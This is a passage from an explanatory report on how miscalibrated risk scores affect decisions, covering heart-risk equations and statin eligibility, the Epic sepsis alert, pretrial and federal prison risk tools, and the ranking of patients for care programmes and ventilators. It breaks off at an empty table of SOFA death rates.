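The 91% figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. A model counted as harmful if it did worse than a default at any threshold in the range, even one that no doctor would use. The researchers accept that this may be too pessimistic. The trials were also old, and their patients were less varied than those in an ordinary clinic. But the improvement from updating is probably overstated, because the researchers corrected and tested each model on the same patients. All of these harms are calculations of what would have happened if doctors had followed the models.

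### Replacing the American heart equations

For years American doctors used the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or death from coronary heart disease, to decide who should take a statin. Guidelines recommended a statin at a predicted risk of 7.5% or more. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues note in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (2026) that the equations overestimate risk in today's population by 40% to 80%, so a predicted risk of 7.5% means a real risk of about 4% to 5%. When the overestimation became known, some critics proposed abandoning risk scores and instead prescribing statins to the kinds of patients who had benefited in trials.

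In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced new equations for cardiovascular risk, called PREVENT, based on data from more than three million adults. PREVENT leaves out race, which the old equations used as a predictor, and adds kidney function and body mass index. It also covers people from age 30 rather than 40, and can estimate risk over 30 years as well as 10.

*Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* compares PREVENT with the old equations in 50,123 patients at Vanderbilt's primary care clinics. The average predicted risk was 7.5% with the old equations and 3.6% with PREVENT. Among the 36,430 patients not already taking statins, switching to PREVENT would have cut the number eligible for them by 78%, and by 83% among women. Spitz and colleagues cite a national projection that using PREVENT with the old 7.5% eligibility threshold would make about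 14.3 million fewer Americans eligible.

### The case against lower scores

Critics of the change can point out that statins work as well as they did before. Someone whose estimated risk drops from 8% to 4% because of a new formula is no healthier and would benefit as much from the drug. If doctors keep the old threshold for prescribing statins, millions of people could lose a useful treatment because their scores became more accurate.

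There is also a dispute about whether PREVENT more accurately predicts a patient's risk without a statin, which is what a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to prescribe one. Many people in modern health records start taking statins later, which prevents some of their heart attacks, so a model fitted to those records will predict the lower rate. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 193,885 Kaiser Permanente patients in Southern California who had no diabetes or known cardiovascular disease and had not taken a statin in the previous two years. Over the next ten years, 49% filled at least one statin prescription.

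The table shows the results for patients with a predicted risk between 7.5% and 10%. The two sets of equations put different people in this band.

| Patients | PREVENT: predicted | PREVENT: observed | Old equations: predicted | Old equations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.6% | 8.1% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| No statin during follow-up | 8.6% | 13.5% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Statin during follow-up | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 3.0% |

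For patients as a whole, PREVENT's predictions are close to the real rate, and the old equations predict almost twice that rate. Among patients who took no statin, the old equations look better and PREVENT underestimates risk. The AUCs were nearly identical, at 0.723 for PREVENT and 0.725 for the old equations, so they don't help to choose between them.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the old equations come closer to a patient's risk without treatment, but their evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. They counted patients as untreated if they had filled no statin prescription before a first heart attack or stroke. Someone who had a heart attack in the second year had little time to start a statin, while someone who stayed well had ten years, so the untreated group contains too many people who fell ill early. After adjustment for deaths from other causes, the rate for untreated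 patients in this band is 10.1% with PREVENT and 6.9% with the old equations. By that measure, PREVENT underestimates risk by about as much as the old equations overestimate it. In the highest band, 10% and over, PREVENT comes much closer. Even so, a score can be well calibrated for people receiving today's care and still understate their risk without it.

Miscalibration may harm some groups more than others. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* notes that the old equations already underestimated risk in people with HIV, and that PREVENT very probably makes this worse because its estimates are even lower. The study had no data on later heart attacks or strokes, so it could not test either set of equations directly.

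### Resetting the threshold

Changing the threshold along with the score answers the first objection. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, which replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline in March 2026, does this. It recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs at a ten-year PREVENT risk of 5% or more, and calls them reasonable from 3% up to 5% after doctor and patient have discussed them. People aged 30 to 59 with a ten-year risk below 3% can also qualify if their LDL cholesterol is between 160 and 189 mg/dL or their 30-year risk is at least 10%.

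Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026) explains the new ten-year risk thresholds. PREVENT estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those from the old equations, so a 3% threshold on PREVENT covers about as many people as a 5% threshold did before. Randomised trials also found that the benefits of statins exceed the harms when the ten-year event rate is about 3% or higher.

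The second reason, the trial evidence, matters more because it bears directly on the trade-off between benefit and harm. Choosing a threshold that keeps the number of patients the same assumes that the old number was right, but that number came from inflated scores. Under the 2018 guideline's 7.5% threshold, a person with a real risk of 4.5% who received a statin because of an inflated score was overtreated. If statins do more good than harm from 3%, that person was better off with the drug, and the guideline's two mistakes, a score that was too high and a threshold that was too high, partly cancelled out. Correcting only the score would then have left some patients without a drug that would have done them more good than harm.

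Spitz and colleagues estimated the combined effect of the new score and the new rules using a national health survey of 2,747 people, who represent 77.8 million adults. The number eligible for statins rose from 31 million under the 2018 guideline to 42.2 million under the 2026 one, and only about 1.6 million people lost eligibility. Most of the expansion has little to do with calibration, since about two-thirds of the newly eligible people qualified only because the new rules use 30-year risk. The 2026 guideline also made HIV infection a sufficient reason to prescribe a statin between the ages of 40 and 75, so treatment in that group no longer depends on scores that underestimate risk. The survey did not record HIV status, so the estimates don't reflect this change.

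The change was much smaller for blood pressure. The 2025 American guideline adopted PREVENT, adjusted the threshold to suit it, and otherwise kept similar rules. An earlier analysis by the same group found almost no net change in the number of people who qualified for blood-pressure drugs.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Heart scores inform decisions that patients and doctors can take weeks to make. Hospitals also use scores that are updated continuously and interrupt staff when they cross a threshold. The best known is for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

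In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong tested this first version on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The model caught a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) both report these results. Later tests gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. One problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could flag patients whom doctors were already treating. Dutta and colleagues describe a study in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

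Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. The table shows the results at the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

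| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

Discrimination was clearly better than in the first version, which had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 in 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, using the definition of sepsis on which the hospitals had trained the model. In a 2025 study, Currey and Tarabichi found an AUC of 0.90 in an emergency department.

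The model produces a score from 0 to 100 that is not a probability, and Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. To measure calibration, they read the scores as percentages anyway and found an average gap of about 5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk, in a population where 2.9% had sepsis. Giving every patient a score of zero would have produced a smaller gap. Even among patients with very high scores, fewer than half had sepsis, so a nurse who reads the score as a percentage will greatly overestimate the risk.

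The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first trial of the model. At Michigan, catching 60% of cases took a threshold of 14, so a threshold of 25 would miss more than 40%. At Emory, a threshold of 25 would catch more than 60%, but with more false alarms. A hospital can deal with this by choosing a threshold from its own data, but it can't safely copy one from elsewhere.

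A score's calibration also depends on how the disease is defined. In the Massachusetts data, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis by the definition used to train the model, 2.0% by the one American public health authorities use for surveillance, and 1.2% by the one used for hospital quality reports. A score perfectly calibrated to the first definition would, on average, predict a risk almost two and a half times the actual rate under the third.

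### False alarms

Critics of the sepsis model complain mostly about false alarms, but even a perfectly calibrated score produces many of them if the threshold is low. How many alarms are false also depends on the base rate and on discrimination. The model had a lower AUC in Oregon than at MetroHealth, but a larger share of the patients it flagged in Oregon had sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

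The number of false alerts per true one also depends on whether a study evaluates the sepsis model by patient or by individual score. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies judge it by each patient's highest score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used both methods on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts system near Boston, with a version of the model that had no local training. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, and there were 6 false alerts for every true one. When they used hourly scores and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

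Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual way of evaluating the model overstates its accuracy. For patients who develop sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves less time for a false alarm. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts to spare their staff, but an early false alarm can then suppress a later correct one. In this study, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53.

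The decision curves from Massachusetts reflect the combined effect of all these problems. Dutta and colleagues found that using the model was better than the defaults only at low thresholds, which suit a hospital willing to accept many false alarms. Accepting them might be reasonable if an alert only sends a nurse to check on the patient, but it is harder to defend if each alert leads to antibiotics.

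### Effects on patients' health

Almost none of this research measured how doctors' use of a score affected patients. The QRISK2 comparison and the tests by Gulati and colleagues checked predictions against actual heart attacks, strokes and deaths, then inferred harm from the treatment decisions that would have followed. Lee and colleagues also recorded actual events but did not compare patients whose doctors used different equations. Spitz and colleagues and the Vanderbilt study counted only how many people would be eligible for drugs. The sepsis studies recorded who developed sepsis, and Wong and colleagues state that they did not design their study to measure effects on outcomes such as mortality.

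Dutta and colleagues found only one study that linked the Epic model to better outcomes. In 2023 Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. This is surprising given the model's poor record, but a change in diagnosis could explain it. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are more alert to sepsis will diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve. A different system, TREWS, has somewhat better evidence. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study did not assign response times at random, and staff may respond faster in cases that are easier to treat.

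A randomised trial could test whether a miscalibrated score harms patients by giving the score to some doctors and not others, but researchers rarely run such trials. They usually have to infer the harm, and they can do so more confidently for some treatments than for others. Large trials have measured the effects of statins, so researchers can calculate fairly reliably what a patient gains or loses when a wrong score moves them across the treatment threshold. The effect of a miscalibrated sepsis alert is harder to infer because it depends on the way busy staff respond to repeated false alarms, which cannot be predicted from a calibration curve.

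## What does miscalibration do in bail and prison decisions?

Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help decide whom to release before trial and on what conditions. Federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN to help decide who can leave early. Like the Epic sepsis model, both produce points rather than probabilities, so judges and officials have to decide for themselves how much risk a score represents.

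### How the Public Safety Assessment works

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. The tool gives each defendant two scores, each from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of new criminal activity before the case ends. It also flags defendants with a raised risk of violent crime. The scores and the flag depend mainly on the defendant's record. The court score counts earlier missed hearings, earlier convictions and any charge already pending. The score for new criminal activity also uses age at arrest, and the flag depends partly on whether the current offence is violent.

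Local officials turn scores into recommendations by writing a matrix, a table that matches scores to release conditions such as a level of supervision. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, point out that two defendants with identical scores can therefore face different conditions in different places. Utah lets its counties adapt the matrix, and San Francisco increases supervision for certain charges regardless of the scores. The matrix works as a threshold, because officials who assign close supervision to a score of 4 are treating everyone with that score as risky enough to need it, even if they don't know how often such people miss court.

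### The New Mexico validation

Severson and colleagues tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts. The table gives the share of defendants at each score who missed court and the share who had a new arrest or charge.

| Score | Missed court | New arrest or charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 16.8% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 28.1% |
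| 5 | 50.0% | 34.0% |
| 6 | 51.5% | 40.4% |

Court appearance fell from 90.0% at a score of 1 to 48.5% at the maximum of 6, so the score clearly separates people by risk. The AUC was 0.71 for missed court and 0.68 for new criminal activity. But the actual rates are hard to guess from the scores. A 4 out of 6 might suggest a risk of about two-thirds, but 37% of people with that score missed court and 28% had a new arrest or charge. The court appearance rates at 5 and 6 are close enough that the difference could be chance, so officials have little reason to treat a 6 more severely than a 5 for the risk of missing court.

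The violence flag is even easier to misread. Of the 1,388 people flagged, 12.7% had a new violent arrest or charge, nearly three times the 4.7% rate among those not flagged. But a judge who takes the flag to mean that a defendant will probably be violent overestimates the risk by a factor of about four or more. The flag's AUC was only 0.58, and it missed most of the people who had a new violent arrest or charge. About 450 of them were unflagged, and about 180 were flagged.

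Even these rates are uncertain. When the researchers looked up cases by hand, their findings on violence agreed with the court system's data 95.7% of the time. Disagreement in the other 4.3% of cases is large relative to the share of defendants with a new violent arrest or charge, which was only about 6%. The study was also meant to include only people released before trial, but its tables list just 83.4% of them as released. If the others stayed in jail, they had little opportunity to fail, and the real failure rates among released defendants are higher. Supervision, which courts ordered for 39% of the sample, may also have lowered the rates.

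Race was missing from the records of 64.6% of defendants, and only 78 people were recorded as Black. Severson and colleagues therefore could not test whether a score of 4 carries the same risk for Black, Hispanic, Native American and white defendants. An earlier study of Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, found no significant racial differences in how well the PSA predicted. That is some reassurance, but the study did not cover the rest of the state.

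### One cut-off for two districts

The risk score's AUC for predicting missed court appearances was almost the same in the First District, around Santa Fe (0.704), and the Thirteenth, which covers Sandoval, Cibola and Valencia counties (0.700). But 65.0% of defendants appeared in court in the First District, compared with 78.9% in the Thirteenth.

Part of this gap exists because defendants in the First District have higher scores. Across all PSA cases, the average court score was 3.15 there and 2.66 in the Thirteenth. In the table above, each extra point goes with about 8 more missed appearances per 100 people, so the difference of about half a point accounts for roughly 4 of the 14 percentage points between the districts. The other 10 remain because defendants in the First District seem more likely to miss court than defendants with the same score in the Thirteenth. Differences in case length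 or supervision could explain this, but a judge who relies on the score would face the same problem whatever the cause.

Suppose the gap of 10 percentage points is the same at every score. A score of 3 would then mean about a 35% risk of missing court in the First District and 25% in the Thirteenth. If New Mexico decided to supervise everyone with a risk of at least 30%, the correct cut-off would be 3 in the First District and 4 in the Thirteenth. A single statewide cut-off of 4 would leave people in the First District who score 3 unsupervised, while a cut-off of 3 would put people in the Thirteenth under supervision at a risk of only about 25%.

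The problem could be larger across the state. Severson and colleagues received 53,268 cases from six districts but had to discard about four-fifths, mainly because jail records were unreliable. Some jails supplied handwritten release logs, and many logs were missing. By the time of the report, 12 of the state's 13 districts were using the PSA, so most were using scores that nobody had been able to check against local outcomes.

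Other tests of the PSA have produced similar or slightly lower AUCs. Severson and colleagues cite figures of 0.67 to 0.70 from Kentucky in 2018. They also cite figures from Bernalillo County in 2021, which were 0.64 for both scores and 0.57 for the flag. A 2024 retest in Bernalillo gave 0.58 to 0.69. Researchers in this field usually call an AUC above 0.71 good. That is a lenient standard for a tool that can affect whether someone goes to jail, because most of the heart models tested by Gulati and colleagues did harm at some threshold even when their AUC was above 0.7.

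### What detention costs defendants

How high the threshold for detention should be depends on how much harm detention does. Defendants who are jailed before trial differ from those who go home, so simply comparing their outcomes would be misleading. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018), the economists Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang instead compared defendants who were assigned, more or less by chance, to stricter or more lenient bail judges. They found that detention made defendants more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty, and less likely to have a formal job later.

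Short jail stays on minor charges can also do harm. In *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (2017), Paul Heaton, Sandra Mayson and Megan Stevenson studied misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas. Detained defendants were 25% more likely to plead guilty than similar defendants who were released, and 43% more likely to receive a jail sentence. An innocent person in jail may plead guilty because it is the quickest way to get out.

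Dobbie and colleagues also found that detention had no net effect on future crime. It prevented some offences while people were in jail, but increased offending afterwards offset this. If that holds generally, the usual calculation overstates the benefit of detention because it leaves out the later crimes that detention causes.

In the New Mexico data, 40.4% of people with the highest score for new criminal activity had a new arrest or charge. Under Corbett-Davies and Goel's rule for setting the threshold, detaining all of them would be worthwhile only if preventing one new offence did about two and a half times as much good as one detention does harm, but many of these offences may be minor. Detaining everyone with a violence flag would be worthwhile only if preventing one violent offence did about eight times as much good as one detention does harm.

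Some people would accept the second trade for a serious assault, but Stevenson and Mayson would not, because they consider even a brief detention extremely harmful. A judge needs the 12.7% figure to make the trade knowingly, and the flag doesn't provide it.

### PATTERN and early release

PATTERN, short for Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, was developed under the First Step Act, a 2018 federal law meant partly to reward prisoners for taking part in rehabilitation. It has separate versions for men and women, each of which predicts two outcomes within three years of release. "General recidivism" means any return to federal custody or any new arrest, except for most traffic offences, and "violent recidivism" means an arrest for a violent offence. A prisoner's points on each scale place them in a category of minimum, low, medium or high risk, and the higher of the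 two categories becomes their overall risk category.

Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programmes. Those at minimum or low risk earn 5 more days if their risk has not risen over two assessments. Over 360 days of programmes, that comes to 180 days of credit instead of 120. According to the Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022), the law also generally allows only prisoners at minimum or low risk to use their credits for early release or a transfer to home confinement or a halfway house.

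Under the scoring guide, a small change in score can move a prisoner into a different risk category. For example, a 28-year-old man might have a non-violent conviction, a moderate criminal history, no history of violence or escape, and a clean record in prison. He gets 28 points for his age and 16 for his criminal history, and loses 2 for finishing high school. If he needs drug treatment but has not completed any, his total on the general scale is 42, which is medium risk. Completing one approved programme takes off 3 points and moves him to 39, the top of the low category. Turning 30 would take off 7 points.

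The category names can also mislead, because a "low" risk on one scale can be about three times as high as a "low" risk on another. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN on 40,293 people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year. Of the men rated low risk on the general scale, 31.4% returned to custody or were arrested again within three years. Of the men rated low risk on the violence scale, 10.3% were arrested for violence.

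PATTERN discriminates better than the PSA, with AUCs from 0.745 to 0.776 for scores at people's last assessment. The researchers calculated these scores from old records, because the people had left prison before the Bureau of Prisons began using the tool in January 2020. One advantage of this test is that nobody's release had depended on the score.

### Different risks at the same score

The National Institute of Justice also compared people of different races who had the same PATTERN score. On the general scale, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to return to custody or be rearrested. Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely and Asian men 9.3 points less likely, while Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. Compared with white women, Black women were 7.9 points less likely and Hispanic women 4.4 points less likely, while Native American women were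 11.1 points more likely.

PATTERN overstates the risk of Black men relative to white men on one scale but understates it on the violence scale. Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same violence score to be arrested for violence.

These figures are all gaps relative to white people, not absolute errors. Suppose an official reads a score of 40 as a 45% risk, when the true rate at that score is 50% for white men and 43% for Black men. The official then underestimates white men's risk by five points and overestimates Black men's by two. If the official read the score as a different percentage, both errors would change, but the gap would still be seven points. Because PATTERN doesn't assign a percentage to each score, researchers can measure only the gap unless they choose a percentage themselves.

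Counts in the same review show what the gaps mean for men in each category of the general scale.

| Men | Low: returned or rearrested | Medium: returned or rearrested | High: returned or rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32% | 63% | 80% |
| Black | 30% | 55% | 76% |
| Hispanic | 31% | 58% | 76% |
| Native American | 56% | 78% | 87% |
| Asian | 20% | 53% | 80% |

Native American men rated low risk had about the same rate as Black men rated medium risk, 56% against 55%. Of these two groups, only the Native American men could qualify for the extra credit and early release on this scale. The comparison is rough because the categories are wide, and men of different races may cluster at different points within them. The low category also included only 459 Native American men. But these problems are unlikely to explain the 24-point gap between Native American and white men rated low risk.

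The gap for Black men has also grown. It was 2 to 3 points among people who left prison in 2016 and 2017. The National Institute of Justice suggests that changing arrest rates may be part of the reason, although the scale already overstated Black women's risk in the data used to develop it.

Three of PATTERN's official reviewers have since tried to build a fairer version. Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, describe the current scores as "not well-calibrated" by race. The fitting process penalises their new model whenever the same score goes with different rearrest rates in different racial groups. They also required that a worse criminal record never lower a person's score and that taking part in programmes never raise it, because a model fitted only for accuracy and equal calibration could reward the wrong behaviour.

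The new model brought the groups' rates closer together, and the overall AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. The largest drop was among Hispanic people, from 0.77 to 0.75. These drops seem small enough to accept given the closer rates.

### Scoring errors and new cut-points

The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) found that earlier documents on PATTERN had printed the wrong points for three items and the wrong boundary between two risk categories. One item gave men 0, 2, 4 or 6 points for recent serious misconduct when it should have given 0, 1, 2 or 3. The Bureau of Prisons had to reassess 1,745 people.

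The reviewers also found mistakes in the data used to set the points. The developers had counted people who only took part in a programme as having completed it, and had treated each day of work in a prison factory as a separate work programme. They had also used age at release, while prison staff used age at assessment. Correcting the data changed 37 of the 60 point weights. When the reviewers applied a provisional corrected version to everyone in federal prison, 5,130 men and 348 women crossed the line between low and medium risk. Among the men, 2,793 moved down to low risk and 2,337 moved up out of low risk.

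These problems were hard to detect from the AUC. It was between 0.77 and 0.79 for the four scales of the flawed version, and between 0.75 and 0.79 when researchers later tested the corrected version on newer groups of prisoners.

The Bureau fixed the misprinted points in 2021 but kept using the faulty weights until the Department of Justice adopted version 1.3 in spring 2022. The 2021 review argued that prisoners had not lost credits, because the pandemic had stopped most programmes. But the Bureau also used PATTERN as one factor in deciding who could go home during the pandemic, so a wrong risk category could have kept someone in a crowded prison.

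In April 2022 the Attorney General also raised the boundary between low and medium risk on the general scales. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports that the change was intended to make more people eligible for credits and reduce racial disparities while still protecting the public. It made a larger share of minority prisoners eligible. But it could not make the same score correspond to the same risk for everyone, as the department acknowledged. Black men just above the new boundary still have a lower risk, on average, than white men with the same score.

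The department kept the boundaries on the violence scales unchanged to protect public safety. Among men released in 2016 and 2017, 9.2% of those in the low category and 20.2% of those in the medium category were arrested for violence. Prisoners rated medium risk on the violence scale normally can't use credits to leave early, no matter how low their general score is.

A prisoner in the correct risk category may still not get the benefit. GAO, the federal audit agency, reported in *Actions Needed to Better Achieve Financial and Other Benefits of Moving Individuals* (2026) that the Bureau had not applied all the time people had earned towards home confinement or a halfway house in 21,190 of the 29,934 cases GAO reviewed. A separate GAO review, *Federal Prisons* (2026), found that staff had not completed all risk assessments on time, partly because of technical problems. For many prisoners,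 these failures may add more days in prison than a miscalibrated score does.

### Would unaided judgement do better?

If courts and prisons gave up these tools, officials would still have to predict who will miss court or commit a crime. Severson and colleagues cite research in which structured tools predicted reoffending better than professional judgement did. They add that judges' predictions are subject to the same uncertainty as a tool's and may reflect the judges' own biases. On this view, a score with an AUC of 0.68 is worth having if a judge's impression is a worse predictor. They recommend that New Mexico keep the PSA as one consideration among several.

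This is a reasonable argument, but the New Mexico study didn't compare the PSA with unaided judges, and neither did the PATTERN reviews. Better prediction also doesn't guarantee better decisions. A judge who sees a 6 and imagines a 90% risk of flight may detain someone whom a judge with no score would have released. Severson and colleagues suggest giving judges the predicted probabilities and their uncertainty along with the scores. This would remove much of the guesswork if the probabilities came from local data, since a single table for New Mexico would repeat the problem of the two districts.

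The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued against PATTERN in a submission published in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022). It said that repeated errors had put tens of thousands of prisoners in the wrong category, and that choosing the boundaries between categories is a policy decision, not a scientific one. The second point is right, but it applies equally to a judge's private sense of how much risk is too much, and people can at least see and dispute a published boundary.

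The ACLU's objection to using arrest data is harder to answer. Police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime, and many people they arrest are never convicted. If police are more likely to arrest a Black man than a white man for the same conduct, arrest data exaggerate the Black man's risk. Relative to white men, PATTERN would then overstate Black men's general risk by more than the measured 6.6 points, and its 4.9-point understatement of their risk on the violence scale could shrink or disappear. Better calibration to arrests would not solve this, because the model would only predict arrests more accurately.

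The ACLU wants PATTERN to predict new convictions instead. In 2023, the Federal Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect the necessary data, but in August 2024 the National Institute of Justice still could not say when the data would be available. The Bureau's May 2026 policy, *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives*, still requires a risk assessment.

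Outsiders can check a formal score more easily than a judge's impression. PATTERN's reviewers could recalculate everyone's points, find the faulty items and identify the prisoners affected. Nobody can do that with the unrecorded reasoning behind bail hearings. But these checks help prisoners only if officials act on the findings. PATTERN's reviewers have reported the racial gaps in every revalidation since 2021, yet the Bureau has not had a corrected scale to use.

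## What does miscalibration do when places, beds or organs are scarce?

A prison service can give early release to everyone who qualifies, but a transplant service with one donor liver and hundreds of people waiting has to rank them and make the first offer to the person at the top. When the number of places is fixed, whether someone gets one depends on how their score compares with everyone else's, so the effect of miscalibration depends on whose scores are wrong.

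### How an error in one group moves the queue

Suppose a city has 200 places in a support programme and 400 applicants in two groups of 200. In each group, 100 people have a 60% chance of needing the programme and 100 have a 40% chance. The table shows who gets the places under three versions of the scores and under a lottery.

| Method | Places for A | Places for B | People in need reached in A | People in need reached in B | Total reached |
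|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| All scores 25 points too low | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Only B's scores 25 points too low | 200 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Lottery | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Lowering every score by 25 points, like doubling every score in the earlier example, doesn't change who gets in. If only group B's scores are lowered by 25 points, the people in B at 60% get a score of 35%, which puts them behind the people in A at 40%. Group A then takes every place, and the programme reaches 20 fewer people in need.

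A city with 200 places can't give everyone a place, so the natural alternative to a score is a lottery. The wrong scores reach no more people in need than a lottery would, and a lottery would at least give group B half the places. If B were the needier group, the wrong scores would reach fewer people in need than a lottery.

An error in the scores changes who gets a place only if it changes the order of the queue. If B's scores were 15 points too low, its people at 60% would score 45%, still ahead of A's people at 40%, and nobody would lose a place. If the error were more than 20 points, B would lose all 100 places. Real queues have people at every level of risk, so even a small error makes a few people near the cut-off lose their places.

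A group can also lose out when its scores are calibrated. Suppose the city knows little about the people in B and gives each of them a score of 50%, the correct average for the group. If there are only 100 places, all of them go to the people in A who score 60%, although half the people in need are in B. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, found this pattern in national data on depression. People in groups where the score separated high-risk from low-risk people better tended to get more extreme predictions, so they were more likely to reach the top of the list. An agency can adjust the ranking to give each group a fairer share, but the adjusted scores are no longer estimates of anyone's risk.

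### Predicting costs to find the sickest patients

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their primary care doctors. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to pick the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using 2013 to 2015 data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider the programme for other patients above the 55th.

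At the same score, Black patients were sicker but cost about the same.

| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Average annual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average annual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The software predicted each patient's medical costs in the coming year, without using race as a predictor. The hospital treated this as a prediction of need, so cost served as a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that mattered. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. The score was therefore badly miscalibrated for health, but testing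 it only against costs would not have revealed the problem because it was well calibrated for cost.

The study's best-known result comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients in the automatic group, those above the 97th percentile, with sicker Black patients below that cutoff until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the researchers chose the replacements by their actual illnesses, which no model can know in advance.

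Three new models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained on the same predictors give a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. In the top 3% of scores, 14.1% of patients were Black when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. Predicting illness instead of total costs also raised the top group's share of all active chronic illnesses from 10.5% to 14.8% and lowered its share of all costs from 16.5% to 12.1%. The switch helps a hospital that wants to reach the sickest patients, but the lower share of costs might be a drawback for one that mainly wants to cut spending.

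The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The gap in illness was real and affected the queue for a programme already running, but the 84% improvement came from a test on past records. The study didn't measure how much the programme would have improved the health of the patients who missed out. Like the hospitals, the researchers assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most.

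### Deciding who would get a ventilator

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American hospitals prepared to ration ventilators and intensive care beds. Their plans, known as crisis standards of care, mostly relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). SOFA gives a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, so the worst possible score is 24. Patients with the lowest scores, who had the best predicted chance of survival, would get priority.

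Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, checked the score against 111,885 intensive care stays in 118 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The table gives death rates calculated from their counts.

| SOFA score | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|
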